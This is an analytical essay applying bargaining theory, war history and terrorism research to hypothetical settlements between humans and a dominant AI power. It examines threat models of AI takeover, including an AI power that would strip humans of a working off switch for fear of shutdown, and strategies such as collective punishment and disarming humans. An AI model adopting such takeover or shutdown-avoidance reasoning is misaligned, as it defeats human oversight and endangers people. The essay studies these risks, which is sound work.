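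A known willingness to refuse can improve the terms that people get. Suppose a proposer gets nothing if its offer is refused, and expects an offer of 20% to be refused half the time and an even split always to be accepted. It would get 40% on average from the low offer and 50% from the even split, so it should offer half. Some AI systems seem to reason this way. In *How does AI distribute the pie*, Araujo and Uhlig report that certain language models offered more than half, and that these apparently altruistic offers reflected the risk of rejection.

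This protection disappears once a refusal would still leave the proposer with more than 20% of the sum, because the low offer is then the better gamble. An AI power that could expect 97% of the resources from a war would not offer humans more than 3%, however stubborn they were.

### Would people accept rule by AI?

Surveys have asked about a milder form of AI rule, in which humans choose to put AI in charge. According to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), 41% of likely US voters aged 18 to 39 would support letting an advanced AI system control most public policy, while 49% would oppose it. Support was 36% for letting AI determine people's rights and 35% for letting it control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war, with 56% opposed in each case.

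The poll covered 1,496 people, none over 39. Support for AI control of militaries fell from 40% among the youngest to 30% among those aged 35 to 39. The Heartland Institute sponsored the poll and presented the results as a warning, so independent replication would be useful.

In other surveys, people are warier. Participants in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) considered how governments might handle taxes, welfare and bail, in most cases with the help of AI. Asked about the government's use of AI, 49.0% wanted less, 31.7% thought the level was about right and 19.3% wanted more. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans to imagine that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. 81% wanted both AI and a human to be used, and 3% wanted to rely on AI alone.

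Some people may accept AI rule because they don't feel that they rule themselves now, so it might not seem like much of a loss. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* averaged 3.0 for trust in government and 5.1 for the feeling that anonymous forces beyond their control make the decisions that affect their lives. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found that most Americans doubt they have any influence over how AI is governed.

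So self-rule is probably not a sacred value for everyone, though it may be for many. These surveys can't show how many, because someone can oppose AI rule but still accept it in return for large enough benefits. All the settlers in Ginges and colleagues' experiments opposed giving up land, but only about half ruled it out no matter how much their people would gain. People might also feel differently about an AI power they had not chosen and could not remove.

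### Weak states that refuse

In 416 BC, Athens demanded that the small island of Melos submit and pay tribute. The Melians refused, although the Athenians were far stronger. Athens besieged the city, killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

Allen and Fordham (2011), in *From Melos to Baghdad*, asked why weak states resist when they have little or no chance of winning. They considered several possible reasons:

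- The weak state may not believe that the stronger one will carry out its threat.
- It may expect guerrilla resistance to make an occupation cost more than it is worth.
- Its people may place a special value on sovereignty or territory.
- Its institutions may make it hard for the government to concede, even if it wants to.

They tested these explanations on two large datasets, one of militarised disputes between states and the other of international crises. They found evidence that both the credibility of threats and the preferences of weak states matter. According to PoliSciData's summary, *Why Weak States Refuse Powerful Demands*, weak states resisted more when threats were less credible, and also when a dispute involved sovereignty or territory, even if they were likely to lose.

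A demand that humans submit to an AI power would involve both sovereignty and territory. Some humans would therefore probably refuse, even after a demonstration of strength had removed all doubt about who would win. States can refuse to give up territory for material reasons as well as on principle, since losing land can make the next demand harder to resist. Governments can hope to recover from a defeat, as many have, but humans who lost to an AI power might have no such hope.

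### When refusal leads to war

Whether a human refusal leads to war depends on what the AI power wanted and whether it needed humans to hand it over.

If the AI power wants something it can easily take, such as a copper mine in an empty desert, human consent hardly matters. It might offer to pay for the mine to avoid trouble, but if humans refused, it could seize the mine anyway, and they would have neither the mine nor the payment. There would be a war only if humans then fought to get the mine back.

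Refusal matters more when the AI power needs people to do something, such as work for it, reveal how a system operates or hand over their weapons. If it would gain more from their compliance than it would lose by forcing them, refusal leads to war. Otherwise it does better to drop the demand. It then neglects the humans, who are better off than if they had believed the threat and submitted.

The Sentinelese and most of the Shompen have refused contact with outsiders. India leaves the Sentinelese alone but plans to build a port on the Shompen's island, and it doesn't need the Shompen's labour or agreement to do so.

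An AI power might also want submission itself. According to Thucydides, the Athenians told the Melians that leaving them independent would make Athens look weak to its subjects. Athens didn't need the island for much else. An AI power watched by rivals might likewise fight over a demand worth little in itself. If humans refused to acknowledge its authority, it would find them harder to ignore than if it only wanted a resource such as copper.

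When an AI power wants resources and humans mainly want to keep their standing, changing the terms may be enough to avoid a war. Suppose the AI power values formal obedience at 0.1 and would lose 2 in a war over it. It should drop the demand even if the risk that humans will fight is small. In August 1945, the Japanese government offered to surrender on the condition that the emperor kept his prerogatives. The Allies insisted that he answer to their commander but did not demand that he give up the throne, and Japan surrendered a few days later. The atomic bombs and the Soviet attack had also put Japan under enormous pressure, so it is hard to tell how much this concession mattered.

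Changing the terms helps much less if humans consider it sacred that they, not machines, have the final say. An AI power that feared a shutdown would want to take away the control humans refused to give up. It could offer them apologies, titles and a ceremonial role in government, but it could not let them keep a working off switch. Even if most people accepted these gestures, some groups might fight on.

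## Divided humanity and groups that reject a settlement

The bargaining model treats humans as one party that either accepts a settlement or fights, but humanity would probably split. Some governments might settle with an AI power while other groups kept attacking it, and countries might compete for its favour or fight on behalf of different AI powers.

### Spoilers

In political science, a spoiler is a group that uses violence to wreck a settlement. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (2000, first published in 1997), Stephen Stedman compared five attempts to deal with spoilers in the civil wars of the 1990s. He thinks making peace creates spoilers, because the parties to a war rarely all want peace at the same time or on the same terms.

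Stedman sorts spoilers by what they want. A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as a share of power or safety for its followers, though it may fight hard to get it. A greedy spoiler asks for more when the risks are low and less when they are high. A total spoiler wants all the power and will never settle for part. A people that only wanted one valley back from an AI power would be a limited spoiler. A group that held human rule sacred and rejected any deal with a machine would be close to a total spoiler.

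Meeting a spoiler's demands can work if the demands are limited. In Mozambique, the rebel movement RENAMO stalled on its commitments and threatened to return to war. The United Nations met its costly demands, and it eventually disarmed, accepted that it had lost an election and took its place in parliament. But concessions to a total spoiler only make it stronger. In Rwanda, a three-year civil war had killed about 10,000 people when the two sides signed a peace agreement in 1993. Hutu extremists who rejected the agreement then launched a genocide that killed more than 800,000 people in under three months.

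It is often hard to tell which type a group belongs to. A group that signs an agreement and then hides its weapons may fear that the other side will cheat, want a better share, or be waiting for a chance to take everything. Stedman found that peace survived where outsiders, usually the United Nations, had a coherent plan for protecting it. He calls his findings provisional, and five cases are too few to establish this firmly. A settlement between humans and an AI power might have no outside protector unless a rival AI power took on the job.

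### How one attack can end a deal

Extremists can wreck a settlement without winning anything by force. In *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter use a game-theoretic model to show how an attack can make the other side doubt the moderates who signed the deal.

Suppose an AI power has settled with human governments and thinks it 70% likely that they honestly mean to keep the deal. Honest governments try to stop extremists, while dishonest ones leave them alone. The AI power can't see what the governments are doing, only whether an attack takes place. If the governments are strong, extremists manage an attack 20% of the time when the governments try to stop them and 80% of the time when they don't. After an attack, the chance that the governments are honest is

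(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38

or about 37%. Now suppose the governments are weak, so that extremists get through 70% of the time even when the governments do their best. The same calculation gives 0.49 / 0.73, or about 67%, so the attack has hardly changed the AI power's mind.

If the AI power would gain as much from a deal with honest governments as it would lose from a deal with dishonest ones, it will keep the deal only while it thinks the governments are more than 50% likely to be honest. A single attack would therefore end its deal with strong governments but not with weak ones. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the main finding of *Sabotaging the Peace*, that extremists are most likely to succeed when the other side thinks the moderates are strong. Human governments that exaggerated their control over their people, perhaps to get better terms, would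 make it easier for extremists to discredit them.

Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), apply this to Israel and the Palestinians. When Yasser Arafat won the 1996 Palestinian election, Israelis concluded he was strong enough to stop attacks by Hamas, and took the attacks that followed as a sign that he didn't want to. Hamas also tended to attack when the two sides were about to ratify or carry out an agreement. Similarly, Iranian radicals took 52 Americans hostage in 1979, three days after Iran's prime minister had met the US national security adviser. The timing suggests the attackers wanted to prevent a reconciliation, but it doesn't show how much of the damage came from doubts about the moderates and how much from anger at the attacks.

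An AI power might also drop a deal with weak governments that it trusts. In the example, it would expect an attack 70% of the time even if it was sure that the governments were honest. It would drop the deal if the attacks harmed it more than peace with everyone else helped it.

### More parties, longer wars

A veto player is a group that can block a settlement by refusing to sign, usually because it could keep the war going alone. Cunningham (2006), in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, argues that civil wars with more veto players last longer. Fewer agreements satisfy everyone, and each party must judge the strength of more opponents. Groups also switch allies or hold out for a better offer.

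A civil war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as one with two, according to Cunningham (2012), in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity*. In his book *Barriers to Peace in Civil War*, which covers more than 200 civil wars since the Second World War, Cunningham also finds that wars with more veto players kill more people, are more likely to involve genocide, and lead to shorter periods of peace. These associations may partly arise because long wars give groups more time to split.

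Holding out can prevent a deal even when everybody would gain from one. In the earlier example where the AI side has a 95% chance of winning, humans could get at most 14.5% of all resources. Suppose three human blocs could each keep fighting alone. Each would accept 1.5% if it had to, but holds out for 5% because it hopes the others will take less. Together they demand 15%, half a percentage point more than the AI side will give. If there were only two such blocs, they would demand 10% and get a deal.

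However, a group that an AI power could easily defeat has no veto. Several countries have nuclear weapons and might count as veto players against the first AI powers. As AI powers grew stronger, fewer human groups would have a veto, until perhaps none did. A settlement might then be easier to reach, because fewer groups would have to agree to it, but humans would get less from it.

### Rival suppliers

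Divided humans can also lose leverage by competing with each other. Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI depends on what it buys.

Suppose two countries can each supply all the electricity an AI power needs. Each had 100 units of welfare before AI and would have 20 without an agreement. The AI power values the electricity enough to accept terms that leave its supplier with 120. One country asks for those terms. The other offers the same electricity on terms that leave it with 110, the first comes down to 100, and they keep undercutting each other until the supplier would be left with 20. Neither will go lower, because it would then be better off with no contract.

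If the second country would have 40 without an agreement, it won't accept less than 40, so the first can win the contract by asking for slightly less. That still leaves the first country far below its old 100. The AI power could lower the amount further by threatening the second country. If the second country's fallback fell from 40 to 25, the first could ask for no more than about 25.

The result assumes that either supplier could meet the whole demand. If each country could supply only 60% of the electricity, the AI power would have to buy from both, and each could charge a high price for the part that the other couldn't provide. Suppliers can also sell jointly as a coalition, but every member would be tempted to break away and sell for slightly less, and the AI power would encourage them to do so.

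Lasting leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something that the AI needs and can't get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's calculations, an elite of 5% of the population controls the AI's supply of computing. Even if the AI gives no weight to human welfare, the elite stays above its pre-AI baseline until the AI could produce 92% of its maximum output without human help. To stay above their own baseline, the other 95% of the population need the AI's alignment to be at least 0.81, on a scale from 0 (no concern for humans) to 1, when it could produce half of its maximum alone, and at least 0.96 when it could produce 90%.

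This gap depends on assuming that the rest of the population has less than half as much bargaining power as the elite and would lose 80% of what it had before AI if talks failed, while the elite would lose only 20%. If the rest of the population matched the elite in both respects, it would need no alignment at the halfway point. Mohseni's result on rival suppliers gives one reason to expect it to have less bargaining power, because ordinary workers are easier to replace than the owners of a chip factory.

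Humans could thus be better off on average while most were worse off. The majority would then depend on how the elite treated them, and Mohseni notes that states tend to be less accountable to their citizens when they rely little on taxing them. If an elite settled with an AI power on humanity's behalf, most humans might also have a reason to reject the settlement.

### Humans on both sides

Barnett told Wei Dai that if irrational humans did cause a war with AI, he didn't expect it to simply pit humans against AI. The siege of the Aztec capital in 1521 supports his view. Hernán Cortés had fewer than a thousand Spaniards, and most of his army came from Tlaxcala and other Indigenous states that opposed the Aztecs. An AI power with few robots of its own might likewise recruit humans whose hatred of their neighbours outweighed their fear of machines.

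Such allies would have leverage while their AI power needed them. The Tlaxcalans, for example, kept some self-government under Spanish rule. But a rival AI power could arm the other side, and outside backing can make a war harder to end. In *Blocking Resolution*, Cunningham (2010) finds that states that intervene in a civil war for their own purposes make it last substantially longer. Peace then requires their consent, which they have less reason to give than the local parties do, because they suffer less from the fighting and expect to gain less from a settlement. An AI power would be in the same position if its human allies suffered most of the deaths.

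An AI power might also support spoilers to wreck a rival's settlement with humans. In Stedman's cases, a spoiler's foreign patrons were slow to admit what it was doing, though they could have been the best people to restrain it.

### Five ways to respond to attacks

Suppose an AI power has settled with most humans and extremists keep attacking it. If it does nothing, it will lose 10 units to the attacks. The table gives invented figures for its losses under five possible responses.

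| Response | Carrying it out | Attacks that still happen | Human output lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the attacks | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Punish all humans | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Rule through human intermediaries | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Let human groups police their own members | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Disarm everyone | 7 | 1 | 3 | 11 |

With these figures, the AI power loses least through self-policing. If each attack did half as much harm, it would lose 5 by ignoring the attacks and 5.5 through self-policing, so it would do better to ignore them. Kydd and Walter think governments often respond too strongly to terrorism, and cite an estimate that the average American is about as likely to die from lightning as from terrorism. Democratic leaders also face pressure from voters to act visibly. An AI power wouldn't, although it might worry about looking weak to its rivals. If it ignored the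 attacks, humans who had kept the peace would keep their terms. But an AI power that ignored small attacks on itself might also ignore attacks on these peaceful humans, and spoilers often assassinate moderates.

If the AI power doesn't need human output, punishing all humans becomes the response with the smallest total loss. That loss falls from 14 to 6, compared with 7 for self-policing. Peaceful humans would suffer along with the attackers, so they would gain little by staying peaceful. Extremists may be hoping for this. David Lake (2002), in *Rational Extremism*, explains that they try to provoke a disproportionate response to win over moderates. In Spain, the government answered attacks by the separatist group ETA by repressing the Basque community, and many Basques who hadn't supported the attacks turned against the government.

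Kydd and Walter add that provocation works only against a moderately brutal government. One that respects the law won't retaliate indiscriminately, and one willing to commit genocide will destroy the people whom the extremists hope to win over. Provocation might fail for the second reason against an AI power that neither needed humans nor cared about them, and the people it destroyed could include those who had kept their side of the deal.

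A milder form of collective punishment is to withdraw benefits from everyone, for example by cutting off medicine until the attacks stop. This too can help the groups that reject a settlement. In Rwanda, the United Nations threatened to pull out its peacekeepers unless the president carried out the peace agreement. The threat put pressure on him, but it encouraged the extremists, who wanted the peacekeepers gone.

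Self-policing works best when a community knows its own members much better than an outsider does. Suppose an attack is worth 3 to the attacker and the penalty is 5. If the AI power catches 30% of attackers, the average penalty is 1.5, too little to deter them. If their neighbours could catch 80%, the average would be 4, which is enough. *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (Fearon and Laitin 1996) describes two ways that ethnic groups keep the peace like this. People may behave because they expect any quarrel to grow into a fight between whole groups. Or each group may overlook offences by members of the other because it expects the other group to punish the offenders.

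Self-policing can survive many attacks, whereas a peace that depends on fear of a wider fight can collapse after one. It would leave peaceful humans with more freedom than any other response except being ignored, though they would have to do the dangerous work of arresting extremists. An AI power would also have to believe that they were trying to stop the attacks. As Kydd and Walter point out, the other side often can't see a crackdown and judges it by whether the attacks stop. Humans would want AI powers to police their own systems in return, but an AI power might not bother to punish systems that harm humans.

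If human groups were too disorganised to police themselves, ruling through intermediaries would be the least burdensome option left in the table, at 9. The AI power would choose local rulers, arm them and hold them responsible for order. Peaceful humans would live under people who owed their position to the AI power. These rulers could call their political rivals spoilers, and they would have some reason not to defeat the extremists completely, since the AI power might then stop needing intermediaries. The rulers might also look like traitors. Kydd and Walter describe how groups competing for the same supporters use violence to prove that they haven't sold out, so intermediaries could provoke some of the attacks they were supposed to prevent.

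Disarming everyone makes sense when even a few attacks would be very damaging. If each attack did four times as much harm, total losses would be 14 under disarmament and 16 under self-policing. Disarmament is easier when the dangerous weapons need rare equipment than when someone could make them in a kitchen. In the long run, it might harm peaceful humans more than any other response, because they would lose their means of punishing the AI power if it broke the settlement. Some who would otherwise have kept the peace might fight to avoid losing those means. Kydd and Walter recommend agreements that limit how far power shifts after a peace, and mention that Confederate officers kept their sidearms after surrendering at Appomattox. Pistols would pose little threat to an AI power, so humans would need to keep something much more threatening.

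### Would better surveillance help?

An AI power might be able to watch humans far more closely than any government can. It could then see whether governments were really trying to stop extremists, so it would no longer learn much about the governments' honesty from an attack.

Take the example of strong governments again, in which an attack cut the chance that they were honest from 70% to 37%. Suppose monitoring shows correctly, 95% of the time, whether they tried to prevent the attack. If it shows that they did, the chance that they are honest is

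(0.7 × 0.2 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.133 / 0.145

or about 92%. The AI power would trust them more after the attack than it had before. Good surveillance would also let it punish the attackers alone, which is the response Kydd and Walter recommend against provocation.

Finding individual extremists is harder because there are so few of them. If one person in a million were planning an attack, that would be about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. A system that judged each person correctly 99.9% of the time would find nearly all of them, but would also accuse about eight million innocent people. A second check, equally accurate and fully independent, would reduce the false accusations to about 8,000. But real checks would probably share some mistakes, since a person who looks suspicious in one set of records may look suspicious in another.

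Accurate information protects peaceful humans only if somebody acts on it. In January 1994, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, warned his headquarters that an informant had described militias trained for genocide and lists of moderate politicians to kill. According to Stedman, Dallaire asked permission to search for hidden weapons independently, but headquarters told him to search only with the local authorities, some of whom the informant had implicated. An AI power with equally good information about planned attacks might stop those on its own data centres and do nothing about attacks on peaceful humans.

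Surveillance would probably also work in only one direction. If an AI system killed people after a settlement, humans might not be able to tell whether its AI power had ordered the attack, failed to prevent it or known nothing about it. They could then abandon a good deal for the same reason that the AI power in the first example did.

Surveillance also doesn't stop humans from undercutting each other, and it could even make their terms worse. In the electricity example, a country with a fallback of 20 could get almost 40 because its competitor would not accept less than 40. An AI power that knew the country's fallback and could make a single final offer would have to give the country only slightly more than 20.
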